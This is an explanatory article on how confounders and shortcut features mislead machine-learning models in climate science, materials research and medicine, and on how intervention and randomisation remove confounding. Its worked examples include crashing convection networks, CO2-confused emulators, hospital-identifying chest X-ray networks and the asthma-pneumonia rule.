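The network had already passed a test in which it stepped a single column forward in time. That test took the effect of the winds from recorded data, so the network's heating could not alter the winds. In the full model, the heating could change them. A little extra moisture near 200 mb made the network predict more rain and more heating below. The heated air rose faster and carried up more moisture, which made the network predict still more rain.

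A stripped-down equation shows when such a loop runs away. Let h be the extra humidity aloft, and suppose it disappears at a rate of h/τ. Suppose also that the network's response to h strengthens the updraught enough to deliver new moisture at a rate of gh. Then

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \left(g - \frac{1}{\tau}\right)h$$

When τ is three hours, 1/τ is 8 per day. The disturbance fades if g is 7 per day, but if g is 9, it grows by a factor of 2.7 every day and is about 400 times its original size after six days. If humidity aloft has no effect on the clouds below, g is zero and the disturbance disappears within hours. The value of g depends on the network's sensitivity and the winds' response to heating, so an accuracy test on recorded columns cannot measure it.

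In the full simulation, very wet storms one grid cell wide appeared near the equator, with intense rain and rising air. Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, report that the run crashed after six days.

### The repair and its limits

Brenowitz and Bretherton trained a new network without the upper-level inputs. It received no temperatures from above about 225 mb and no humidity from above 450 mb or 375 mb (the paper gives both figures). The coupled model then ran for up to 100 days without crashing. The network's drying and moistening responses became about ten times weaker and looked more like Kuang's, although large oscillations remained in the response to humidity near 500 mb.

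Forecasts also improved. The new network accounted for around 60% of the variance in heating and moistening in the lower troposphere. Over a ten-day forecast, errors in temperature and humidity with the network were about half those of the same coarse model without a parametrization. That model is a weak baseline, because it rains only when a whole 160 km cell becomes saturated, and it crashed after nine days. The researchers would have preferred to compare the network with a conventional parametrization, but nobody had built one for this model.

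The repaired model's climate still drifted. Tropical rainfall minus evaporation declined until it was 40% too weak, and the overturning circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks farther away, lost half its peak strength over the forecast. A simplified treatment of surface friction probably explains some of the changes in the winds. Brenowitz and Bretherton also suspect that the network made the moisture too even. Rainfall increases roughly exponentially with the water in a column, so the same amount of water produces more rain on average when it is spread unevenly. If rain doubles with every extra 5 mm of water, for example, two columns holding 45 and 55 mm produce half and twice the rain of a 50 mm column, so together they average 1.25 times the rain of two columns holding 50 mm each.

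To stabilize the model, the researchers removed the network's upper-level inputs and also set its heating and moistening at those levels to zero, apart from a later correction for average errors. The stable run alone therefore does not prove that the inputs caused the instability.

### Predicting a crash in advance

The 2020 study tested the inputs separately. Brenowitz and colleagues combined a network's linear response function with simplified equations for gravity waves, the ripples that spread when buoyancy pulls displaced air back towards its original height. The combined equations give the speeds of the possible waves at each wavelength and whether they grow or fade. This extends the calculation of g − 1/τ above to every level of the atmosphere, and it takes far less computation than running the climate model.

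They started with the original network's response function and set the entries for the upper-level inputs to zero, leaving its outputs alone:

| Upper-level inputs kept | Fastest growing wave | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Humidity and temperature | 50 m/s | Crashed |
| Humidity only | 50 m/s | Not run |
| Temperature only | 100 m/s | Not run |
| Neither | 1 m/s | Stable |

Removing both inputs eliminated the fast-growing waves, which supports the original diagnosis. Removing humidity alone did not eliminate them, so temperature aloft was also part of the problem. Some growing disturbances remained in every case, but they barely moved, and the stable run suggests that they do not cause crashes.

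The same repair failed on another network. Brenowitz and colleagues studied two networks trained on a different model, which runs a small cloud simulation inside each coarse column. One supported simulations lasting several years, even though it used all the upper-level inputs. Simulations with the other crashed within 2 to 15 days, and still crashed after about three days when the researchers removed the top half of its temperature and humidity inputs. They suspect that this network fitted its data poorly. Averaging its predictions over 128 randomly altered copies of each input kept the model running longer, but only when the alterations had a standard deviation of about 20%.

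The training data may explain the difference. In the second model, the coarse column's state goes into the small cloud simulation, which then returns the heating and moistening. The data therefore separate the clouds' inputs from their effects. In the 4 km data, each saved state already contained the moisture that the storms had lifted.

### Choosing the inputs automatically

Brenowitz and Bretherton called their repair "a rather crude human intervention" and hoped for a method that would find the causal inputs automatically. Fernando Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues tried this in 2024, using data from the model with embedded cloud simulations. They applied causal discovery, a family of methods that infer causal links from patterns of independence in data. They then built a separate network for each output and gave it only the inputs identified as causes.

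Kühbacher, Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physically Consistent Deep Learning For Climate Model Parameterizations*, report that causally informed networks were as accurate as ordinary ones on recorded data. The ordinary networks, unlike the causally informed ones, had used temperatures in the stratosphere, the layer above the troposphere, to predict heating and moistening far below. Accuracy therefore gave no reason to prefer the causally informed networks, although they were more plausible.

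However, removing implausible links did not solve the problem of crashes. Kühbacher and colleagues cite the same 2024 work as finding that non-causal correlations were not closely related to instability in coupled models, which agrees with the 2020 result for networks trained on that kind of data. Other crashes therefore need different explanations, but the crash in Brenowitz and Bretherton's model is still good evidence that a reversed relation can destabilise a simulation.

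Causal discovery is slow and requires expert tuning, so Kühbacher and colleagues developed an alternative that learns which inputs to block. It trains a network with a penalty on the size of the weights in its first layer, which pushes the weights of less useful inputs towards zero. It then blocks every input whose weights fall below a threshold and continues training with the rest. For each of 65 outputs, the researchers tried 20 thresholds and kept the one with the lowest training error. The resulting networks were about as accurate as the causally informed ones, also avoided the implausible links to the stratosphere, and took about a third as much computing.

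This method selects inputs that help prediction, so in the rainfall example it would tend to keep the moisture probe. The evidence that it found physical drivers comes from checking its results against known physics. For instance, when the researchers trained on a climate with seas 4 °C warmer, the inputs selected for moistening extended higher, as expected, because storms reach higher in a warmer climate. The researchers did not test the networks inside a running climate model.

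Hickman, Trajkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Climate Emulation with Bayesian Filtering*, built a causal graph into an emulator, a model trained to imitate an entire climate simulation. Their method groups locations into a small number of hidden variables and learns which variables influence which others at later times. A user can then change one hidden variable and trace the effects. The method recovered the graph well from artificial data with known links. The proof that the graph is identifiable requires each location to depend on only one hidden variable, which the researchers call a strong assumption.

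### Carbon dioxide and sea temperature

Training emulators on the historical record introduces another ambiguity, because carbon dioxide, sea surface temperature and air temperature have all risen together. Many emulators simulate only the atmosphere and take sea surface temperature as an input. In these emulators, most of the near-surface air warming should come from the sea. Physics-based models with prescribed sea temperatures reproduce the historical warming even when carbon dioxide stays at its pre-industrial level.

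This is another case of underspecification. Let S and C be the rises in sea temperature and carbon dioxide, each scaled to match the warming of the air. Then aS + (1 − a)C fits the trend for any value of a, but if an investigator holds carbon dioxide fixed, only a fraction a of the warming remains. Sea temperature also varies from year to year in ways that carbon dioxide does not, which could in principle reveal the right value of a. But models are usually trained to predict only a few hours or days ahead, and a slow trend makes almost no difference over such short periods.

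The evidence is clearest for ACE, a family of emulators from the Allen Institute for AI. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) reported that the second version followed 80 years of temperature trends closely, but that its separate responses to sea temperature and carbon dioxide were not entirely realistic. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) tested these responses in ACE emulators trained on output from SHiELD, a physics-based model, so running SHiELD itself gave the correct responses for comparison.

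With carbon dioxide fixed at its 1979 level and sea temperatures rising as observed, the historical emulator simulated only about 0.3 °C of warming between 1980 and 2020, clearly less than SHiELD did. When the researchers made the sea 4 °C warmer without changing carbon dioxide, the emulator simulated only slight warming of the air over the sea, and cooling over land.

Another ACE emulator was trained on climates that had already adjusted to one, two or four times a recent level of carbon dioxide, so each concentration came with a matching sea temperature. When Clark and colleagues suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, the emulator's lower atmosphere reached the final climate in about 90 days, long before the sea had warmed, whereas SHiELD took years.

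The latest version, ACE2.5-ERA5, still has the problem. In *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) trained the model on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a forecasting model. It tracked global warming from 1940 to 2020 with an error of 0.05 °C. With carbon dioxide fixed at its 1940 level, its warming trend after 1980 fell to about half the observed trend (*a* ≈ 0.5). Nobody can observe the true trend under those conditions, but McGibbon and colleagues judge the reduction too large to be physical, because a warming sea should warm the land even when carbon dioxide is fixed.

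The emulators did better in the stratosphere, which cools as carbon dioxide rises. When carbon dioxide was held fixed, the cooling disappeared, as it should. Carbon dioxide is the main cause of the trend there, so relying on it gives roughly the right answer.

### Removing carbon dioxide or varying it

Leaving carbon dioxide out of a model's inputs, as Brenowitz and Bretherton did with the upper levels, prevents the model from relying on it. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, excluded it when comparing eight AI climate models. They were concerned that a model could use a steadily rising input to identify the date and memorise when events such as major El Niños happened. Without carbon dioxide, some models, including the ACE entry, underestimated the historical warming. Three others reproduced most of the trend from sea temperatures alone, according to Yermakov, Arcomano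 and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*. The weakness is therefore not shared by all emulators, although these results do not show how the other models would behave if they received carbon dioxide.

Yermakov and colleagues tried to improve ACE by hiding up to 20 randomly chosen inputs at each training step, so that it could not depend too heavily on any one of them. For 2015–2024, years outside the training data, this reduced the shortfall in the warming trend from 0.28 to 0.18 °C per decade, but it also made the model's total atmospheric moisture drift further from the record.

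A model without carbon dioxide as an input cannot predict the effect of changing it, so Clark and colleagues instead produced data in which carbon dioxide varied independently of sea temperature. They ran nine five-year SHiELD simulations in which the sea warmed by 1 °C per year while carbon dioxide jumped every 30 days to a new random level, from one quarter to four times a central value. They then trained two versions of a new emulator, each on 90 simulated years of data. One version's data included 30 years from these random runs, while the other's came only from the older kinds of simulation.

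Both versions did reasonably well near the surface with carbon dioxide fixed at its 1979 level, so more varied data and a newer design had already helped. The version trained on the random runs did better in harder tests. With the sea 4 °C warmer, it matched SHiELD's pattern of warming with a typical error of 0.22 °C, while the other was much less accurate. When carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled, it adjusted at the right pace, but the other had still not reached the correct climate after ten years. The better emulator still made an error in one of four 1,000-year runs, abruptly warming by 1.6 °C after about 500 years.

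Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, say that an AI climate model must at minimum take each outside influence on the climate as an input that researchers can change separately. Clark and colleagues met this requirement for carbon dioxide, but not for methane or for aerosols, the fine particles that also affect the climate. The historical record cannot supply the missing data because it contains only one course of events, in which these influences changed together. Simulations from physics-based models can, but an emulator trained on them inherits those models' errors, and the models still disagree about how much warming a given rise in carbon dioxide will cause.

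## Hidden differences between laboratories, hospitals and research groups

Large scientific data sets often combine records from several laboratories, hospitals or research groups. Each source has its own equipment, habits and specialities, and these leave traces in the data. If the source also influences the outcome, it is a confounder, and a model can predict the outcome by identifying where each record came from.

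### How a source creates a correlation

Suppose two laboratories make solar cells and photograph them. Laboratory A's cells have an average efficiency of 20% and laboratory B's 16%. A's camera also takes brighter pictures, with an average brightness of 2 units against 0. Within each laboratory, brightness and efficiency are independent, with standard deviations of 1 unit and 2 percentage points. Let X be the brightness, Y the efficiency and S the source. The covariance in the pooled data has two parts:

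$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = E[\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y \mid S)] + \mathrm{Cov}(E[X \mid S],\,E[Y \mid S])$$

The first part is the average covariance within a laboratory, which is zero here. The second is the covariance of the laboratories' averages. If each laboratory supplies half the cells, A's averages are 1 unit and 2 points above the overall means and B's are the same distance below, so the second part is 1 × 2 = 2. The pooled variances are 2 and 8, so the correlation is 2/√(2 × 8) = 0.5.

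The best straight line predicts an efficiency of 17 + X, with an average squared error of 6, compared with 8 for always guessing the overall average of 18. A test on held-out cells from the same two laboratories would confirm this advantage. But if a third laboratory has a camera like A's and cells like B's, the line's average squared error there is 14, while always guessing 18 still gives 8.

Small differences in many features can together reveal which laboratory, hospital or research group produced the data. If the average of a normally distributed feature differs between two laboratories by half a standard deviation, a guess based on that feature alone will be wrong 40% of the time. With 100 independent features of this kind, the error rate falls to 0.6%. Images and lists of chemical properties contain many such features, so a flexible model can often identify the source even when the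 source is not one of its inputs.

### Batch effects

In biology, the source may be a batch, such as a plate of samples that one person stained on one day. Biologists call the resulting differences between batches batch effects. Suppose a disease raises a measurement by δ, and plate 1 reads higher than plate 2 by β. If a share p of the diseased samples and a share q of the healthy ones are on plate 1, the average difference between diseased and healthy samples is

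$$\delta + \beta\,(p - q)$$

When both plates have the same mix of diseased and healthy samples, p equals q and the batch effect cancels. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the difference between the two groups is δ + 0.8β, but comparing samples within each plate still gives δ. If all the diseased samples are on plate 1 and all the healthy ones are on plate 2, the data determine only the sum δ + β, and no analysis of them can separate the disease effect from the plate effect.

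*Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, points out that most early papers on diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays took their images of patients without COVID-19 from a public collection of children aged 1 to 5 at a single medical centre in Guangzhou. If the images with COVID-19 come from adults, a model can score well by telling adults from small children.

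Batch effects can be hard to spot. Narayanaswamy, Geraschenko and colleagues (2019), in *It's easy to fool yourself*, describe two biomedical data sets on which their models performed well. When they looked more closely, they found that one data set contained biases from systematic errors in how it was produced, and the other contained a signal unrelated to the prediction task.

### Authors, journals and years in materials science

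Research groups in materials science tend to specialise, and some materials are even named after a laboratory. UiO-66, a metal-organic framework (MOF), is a porous crystal of metal atoms linked by organic molecules and is named after the University of Oslo. In *Clever Materials*, Jablonka (2026) tested whether a model could predict a material's properties from who published it, where and when.

Jablonka trained three models for each of five data sets. A direct model predicted the property from chemical descriptors, which are numbers calculated from a material's formula or structure, such as the average radius of its atoms. A metadata model used the same descriptors to predict the publication's authors, journal and year. A proxy model then predicted the property from those predictions alone. Jablonka divided each data set at random into ten parts and tested the models on each part after training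 them on the other nine. During testing, the proxy model never received the true authors, journal or year.

The descriptors revealed a good deal about the publications. For molecules used in a type of organic light-emitting diode, the metadata model identified the author with 55% accuracy among the 1,000 most prolific. For one set of MOFs, it predicted the year of publication with an average error of about two years. The proxy models' success varied:

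| Task | Entries | Direct model | Proxy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a perovskite solar cell among the 10% most efficient? | 4,753 | Accuracy 0.899 | Accuracy 0.900 |
| Is a MOF among the 10% most stable when heated? | 3,131 | Accuracy 0.923 | Accuracy 0.901 |
| Does a MOF survive removal of its solvent? | 2,179 | More accurate than the proxy | Accuracy 0.655 |
| What wavelength does a molecule emit? | 2,119 | Smaller error than the proxy | Better than guessing the average |
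| What is a battery material's capacity? | 33,701 | Better than the proxy | No better than guessing the average |

The two accuracies of about 0.90 are close to what a model would get by always answering "no", since that is the right answer for the 90% of materials outside the top 10%. Jablonka's baseline instead guessed "yes" at random for about 10% of materials, which gives an accuracy of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. In the perovskite task, neither model was noticeably more accurate than always answering "no". In the MOF task, the direct model reduced the error rate from 10% to 7.7%, but the proxy model only reduced it to 9.9%.

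A model with an accuracy of 0.90 can still be useful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 materials belong to the top group, and a model picks 100 materials and gets 50 right. Its 50 misses and 50 false alarms add up to 100 errors, the same number as always answering "no", but half of its picks are good. Other metrics can distinguish the two models. For MOFs under heat, Jablonka found that the proxy model's success was smaller or absent on other metrics, or when the models had to predict the temperature at which a MOF decomposes. The perovskite result also depended on the metric.

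The evidence from solvent removal is more robust, because the proxy model beat simple baselines on every metric Jablonka tried. On some metrics, such as precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct), it came close to the direct model.

A strong proxy model would not prove that the direct model relies on authorship, because the proxy's inputs also come from the chemistry. Suppose one group publishes only zirconium frameworks and another only zinc ones. Predicting the group then amounts to identifying the metal, which may itself affect stability. Jablonka allows for this, concluding that when the two models perform equally well, we cannot tell from the score whether the direct model learned chemistry or a shortcut. Holding back all the work of some groups for testing, or everything published after a certain year, would be more informative than a random split, which can put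 one group's materials in both the training and the test data.

The problem does not arise in every data set. In the battery data, descriptors still gave some information about who had published a material and when, but the predicted metadata did not help predict its capacity. Chemists have also begun to look for the problem in drug research. Jablonka cites a 2025 report by the company Leash Biosciences, which suggests that models may predict a compound's biological activity partly by using clues to who made it.

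### Reading an alloy from noise

A single measurement set-up can also leave traces that a model uses. In X-ray diffraction, a crystal scatters a beam strongly only at angles θ that satisfy Bragg's law:

$$n\lambda = 2d\sin\theta$$

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the spacing between layers of atoms and n is a whole number. Each crystalline phase has its own spacings, so it produces its own set of peaks, known as Bragg reflections. The relative strength of the peaks shows how much of each phase a sample contains. Ti–6Al–4V, a common titanium alloy, has two phases, alpha and beta.

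In October 2026, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published a comparison of two neural networks that estimate the proportions of these phases. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, the researchers first trained both networks on ordinary photographs from ImageNet. They then trained one on simulated diffraction patterns as well, and fine-tuned both on the same 250 experimental patterns.

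The networks were about equally accurate in conventional tests. But robustness tests and attention maps, which show the parts of the input that a network weights most heavily, revealed that the network with the extra training relied on the Bragg reflections, while the other used background texture and pixel noise.

Noise can help only if it varies with the proportions of the phases. This could happen, for instance, if the patterns were recorded while the alloy was heating up, since heating changes both the phases and the background. The initial training may also have played a part. The Register's *Object-recognition AI* (2019) reported that networks trained to recognise objects tend to rely on texture more than shape, and a network could carry this tendency over to diffraction patterns. Simulated patterns would counteract it if their noise had no link to the phases, because only the reflections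 would then help to reduce the error.

Simulations are only a partial solution. *opXRD* (2025), which introduces a database of 92,552 experimental patterns, reports that models trained on simulated patterns have had limited success with real ones, especially those with high noise and background. Mehdi and colleagues' better network was trained on both simulated and real patterns.

Researchers have often judged such networks by their error alone. *Phase Identification in Synchrotron X-ray Diffraction Patterns of Ti–6Al–4V* trained networks on 3,008 patterns of the same alloy. The best network estimated the beta-phase share in a separate set of 1,100 patterns with an average error of at most 0.016, and the study concluded that such networks were remarkably reliable. But if background and phase vary together in both sets of patterns, a network that relies on the background will also have a low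 error.

Attention maps also need some caution. Raghavan, Pratiush and colleagues (2026) note in *SPEAR* that ordinary attention tends to follow the most intense peaks, whether or not they matter for the property, and can shift between very similar samples. Several peaks may also move together as a material's composition changes, which makes it hard to tell which one matters. *SPEAR* proposes training the network to spread its attention more smoothly, and tests this by having it predict the position of a peak that was not the brightest. The correct place to look was known in advance, and the resulting map emphasised the relevant peak. The robustness tests on Mehdi and colleagues' networks are therefore an important addition to the maps.

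### Chest X-rays that reveal the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The labels that mark the left or right side of the body helped, but so did many other parts of the image.

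Knowing which hospital an image came from also helped predict pneumonia. In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% in the NIH data and 1.0% in the Indiana data. Part of this gap may come from differences in labelling. Different programs extracted the NIH and Mount Sinai labels from written reports, while people labelled the Indiana images by hand.

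Zech and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Consider a rule that ignores the image and gives every Mount Sinai patient a high score and every NIH patient a low one. Let a be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and b the share of the other images that do. The rule ranks a pair correctly with probability a(1 − b), ranks it wrongly with probability (1 − a)b, and otherwise produces a tie. Therefore

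$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - b}{2}$$

In the full data, a is 0.915 and b is 0.201, which gives an AUC of 0.857. Zech and colleagues obtained 0.861 for this rule on the test images.

They then trained networks on images from one hospital or both, with the following AUCs:

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both together | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | | 0.725 |
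| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 within the two hospitals, about the same as the networks trained on each hospital alone. Much of its apparent advantage came from pairs of images from different hospitals, which a network can often rank correctly just by recognising the hospital.

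In Indiana, the network trained on both hospitals had a higher AUC than either network trained on one hospital, so its drop from 0.931 to 0.815 does not show that training on both made it worse elsewhere. The Indiana estimates are also imprecise because only 39 of the images showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the network trained on both hospitals was 0.745 to 0.885.

To isolate the effect of the hospital, Zech and colleagues built new training sets, each with 10,000 patients from both hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. In one set, both hospitals had a rate of 5%. In others, one hospital had a rate of 9% and the other 1%, so that the hospital alone would predict pneumonia with an AUC of 0.71. The networks trained on unequal rates did better than the balanced one on new images from the same mixture as their training data, but significantly worse on images from Indiana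 than on that mixture. The balanced network did about equally well on both. Because the researchers set the rates themselves, this experiment is stronger evidence than the original comparison that networks exploit differences between hospitals.

Testing a network at a new hospital does not always reveal such problems, because good average performance can hide them, as in the chest X-ray experiment by Salaudeen and colleagues.

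### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

Medical records also reflect how doctors treated each patient. In the best-known example, a mid-1990s project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one of the methods produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

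This was a true pattern in the data. Patients with both asthma and pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that patients with asthma probably also noticed breathing trouble earlier and sought help sooner. Both explanations come from doctors the researchers consulted, not from an experiment.

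The rule would be dangerous if a hospital used it to decide whom to admit. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die when they receive intensive care, 30% would die at home, and 11% of other patients die. A model trained on these records correctly predicts a 5% risk for asthmatic patients. If the hospital therefore sends them home, 30% of them die. The records can be used to estimate P(death | asthma), but the decision depends on P(death | asthma, do(home)), the risk if asthmatic patients are sent home. If no asthmatic patients in the records stayed at home, that risk cannot be estimated from them, however many patients they cover.

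Asthma can appear protective here without a confounder because it leads to intensive care, which improves survival. The misleading figure comes from this causal path, which the hospital's decision would cut.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they couldn't find out what other such patterns the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially intensive treatment, and a network could then have recommended sending them home.

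Caruana and colleagues later returned to the project's records of 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom had died. They used a model whose prediction is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, plus terms for a few pairs of inputs:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here y records whether the patient died, and g converts a probability into a score. Plotting each curve shows how an input affects the score. The model's AUC was 0.858, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843 and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) at 0.846, so making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy in this comparison.

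The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same explanation. It also gave lower risks to patients whose blood urea nitrogen had not been measured. Doctors probably skipped this test for patients who looked healthy, so a missing value indicated their judgement. If a hospital began testing everyone, that information would disappear.

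In a model of this kind, an expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it to show a higher risk. Deleting it makes the model treat an asthmatic patient like an otherwise similar patient without asthma, which may still understate the risk. The correct curve has to come from medical knowledge or other data. Removing asthma from a neural network's inputs and retraining the network is less reliable, because wheezing was also among the 46 inputs and could partly stand in for asthma.

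### Useful predictions and harmful decisions

According to *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), this kind of pneumonia model is correct for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under existing care, and asthmatic patients will continue to receive intensive care whatever the insurer predicts. A hospital that uses the model to decide admissions, however, changes that care.

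The usefulness of the chest X-ray network depends mainly on where it is used. If one service screens images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH, a higher initial estimate for Mount Sinai patients is reasonable as long as the pneumonia rates really differ. A doctor at one of the hospitals gains nothing from this, because all of that doctor's images come from the same place. The relevant AUC for that doctor is 0.805 or 0.733, depending on the hospital, not the combined 0.931.

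A network that ranks patients fairly well at another hospital can still give badly wrong probabilities there. Zech and colleagues compared predicted and actual rates using a calibration slope, which is 1 when the actual rate rises in step with the prediction. The slope was 0.047 when a network trained at Mount Sinai was applied to NIH patients, and 10.4 when one trained at NIH was applied to Mount Sinai patients. A doctor who treated everyone with a predicted risk above a fixed threshold, such as 20%, could therefore treat far too many patients at one hospital and miss most of the cases at the other.

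A network that estimates an alloy's phases from background noise could give accurate readings as long as the instrument, samples and procedure stay the same. A new detector or a longer exposure could change the noise without changing the alloy, and the readings might then show a change in the alloy that had not happened. If heat linked the noise to the phases, the readings would also be poor evidence for a theory about how the alloy responds to heat.

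In materials research, a model that identifies research groups may correctly predict the efficiency of the next solar cell that a successful group reports. It is much less useful for deciding which new composition to make, because copying a group's usual ingredients does not reproduce its skill in making cells. Using the model for this purpose would probably waste laboratory work, and the waste can grow when an automated laboratory chooses each experiment from the model's last prediction.

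## What intervention and randomisation achieve

In the previous section, the models learned spurious relations because hospitals, laboratories and doctors' decisions influenced which cases had which inputs. A researcher who sets an input directly removes that influence. If the researcher sets it at random, nobody needs to know what the influences were.

### Removing the arrows into X

Setting X removes every arrow into X in the causal graph, including any from a confounder. The confounder still affects Y but can no longer make X and Y move together. Any correlation that remains comes from X's effect on Y, either direct or through other variables.

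The computer scientist Elias Bareinboim and colleagues give an invented example in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistance usually comes with high blood pressure, and doctors usually prescribe a certain drug for high blood pressure, so 86% of resistant patients take the drug, compared with 10% of the others. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else:

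| | Share of patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 25% | 100% | 70% |
| Not resistant | 75% | 0% | 30% |

If everyone took the drug, only the resistant 25% of patients would survive. If nobody took it, 40% would survive (0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30%), so on average the drug lowers survival by 15 percentage points. Yet 74% of patients who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. The drug appears to raise survival by 42 points because most of the people who take it are resistant.

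### Why random assignment works

Nobody can give the drug to everyone and also to no one, so an experiment has to compare two groups. Write Y(1) for a patient's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) for the same patient's outcome without it. Let T be 1 for patients who get the treatment and 0 for the rest. The difference between the groups' average outcomes is

$$E[Y \mid T=1]-E[Y \mid T=0] = E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid T=1] + \big(E[Y(0)\mid T=1]-E[Y(0)\mid T=0]\big)$$

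The term before the bracket is the average effect of the treatment on the patients who got it. The bracket is the confounding, the difference that would have existed between the groups even if nobody had been treated. In the drug example, the effect on those treated is 14 points, because doctors mostly gave the drug to patients it helps. The confounding adds 28 points, for an apparent benefit of 42.

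Now suppose a coin toss decides who gets the drug. The toss is independent of everything that came before it, including resistance, blood pressure and influences nobody has thought of. It is therefore also independent of how each patient would fare with and without the drug. The bracket becomes zero, and the remaining term becomes the average effect in the whole population, −15 points. A researcher could find this effect without knowing about resistance.

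Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over all possible random assignments, though it may be wrong in any one trial. For example, suppose four patients would score 1, 2, 3 and 6 without treatment, and the treatment adds 2 to each score. The six ways to choose two of them for treatment give differences in means of −1, 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5. These average 2, the true effect, but none of them equals 2. With larger groups, most trials come closer to the true effect.

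The same reasoning applies to the two instruments in the warm room. Suppose the investigator uses a chance device to decide where to set the first needle, over the same spread of values as before. X then no longer depends on the temperature Z, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z) + \mathrm{Cov}(X,e_Y) = 0$$

When the investigator only watched the needles, the covariance of X and Z was 1, which produced a slope of 1. Setting X at random removes this covariance, so the slope is 0. If X does influence Y, with Y = bX + 2Z + e<sub>Y</sub>, the slope is b instead of b + 1. When b is zero, the standard error of the slope is about √(5/(2n)), or 0.05 after 1,000 random settings.

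Randomisation guards against confounding only when researchers compare the groups as they were assigned. In the Coronary Drug Project, a US trial of drugs for men who had survived a heart attack, 15% of the men who took at least 80% of their placebo pills died within five years, compared with 28% of those who took fewer. The pills contained no drug, so the gap presumably arose because men who take pills as instructed differ in other ways from those who don't, or because illness made some men stop. Researchers therefore usually compare everyone assigned to the treatment with everyone assigned to the placebo, regardless of what they took. This measures the effect of being offered the treatment, which tends to be smaller than the effect of taking it.

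### The laboratory's way and Fisher's

Physicists established causes long before anyone randomised. In 1648 Florin Périer carried a mercury barometer up the Puy de Dôme, a mountain in central France, at the request of his brother-in-law, Blaise Pascal. The mercury stood about 8 cm lower at the top. At the foot of the mountain, a monk watched a second barometer all day and saw no change. A shift in the weather would have changed both readings, so one trip was good evidence that the altitude caused the drop.

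In the laboratory, experimenters hold other conditions fixed, shield the apparatus from outside influences, and switch the supposed cause on and off. Releasing a body from rest to tell two laws of attraction apart is an experiment of this kind. In the warm room, a thermostat would hold Z fixed, and the second needle would then show only its own noise when the experimenter moved the first. Fixing Z also reduces the variance of Y from 5 to 1, so the experimenter needs only a fifth as many measurements for the same precision.

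The method suffices when the investigator knows which influences matter and can control them, and when the object returns to the same state between tests or has near-identical copies. An investigator who didn't know that temperature mattered would not control it. If the room warmed up during the day and all the tests with the cause switched on took place in the afternoon, temperature would confound the result. When tests are run in the order on, off, off, on, the "on" and "off" tests happen at the same time on average, which cancels a steady drift but not an irregular one.

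In 1919 the statistician Ronald Fisher joined Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, where this degree of control was impossible because neighbouring plots of land differ in soil, drainage and pests. Fisher therefore let chance decide which plot received which treatment.

Fisher's *The Design of Experiments* (1935) explains the reasoning with the example of a woman who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. She receives eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and has to pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone who can't taste the difference has a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right. Nobody could make the cups identical in every other respect, since the uncontrolled causes are, in Fisher's words, "strictly innumerable". The 1 in 70 chance still holds because the random order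 is unrelated to those causes.

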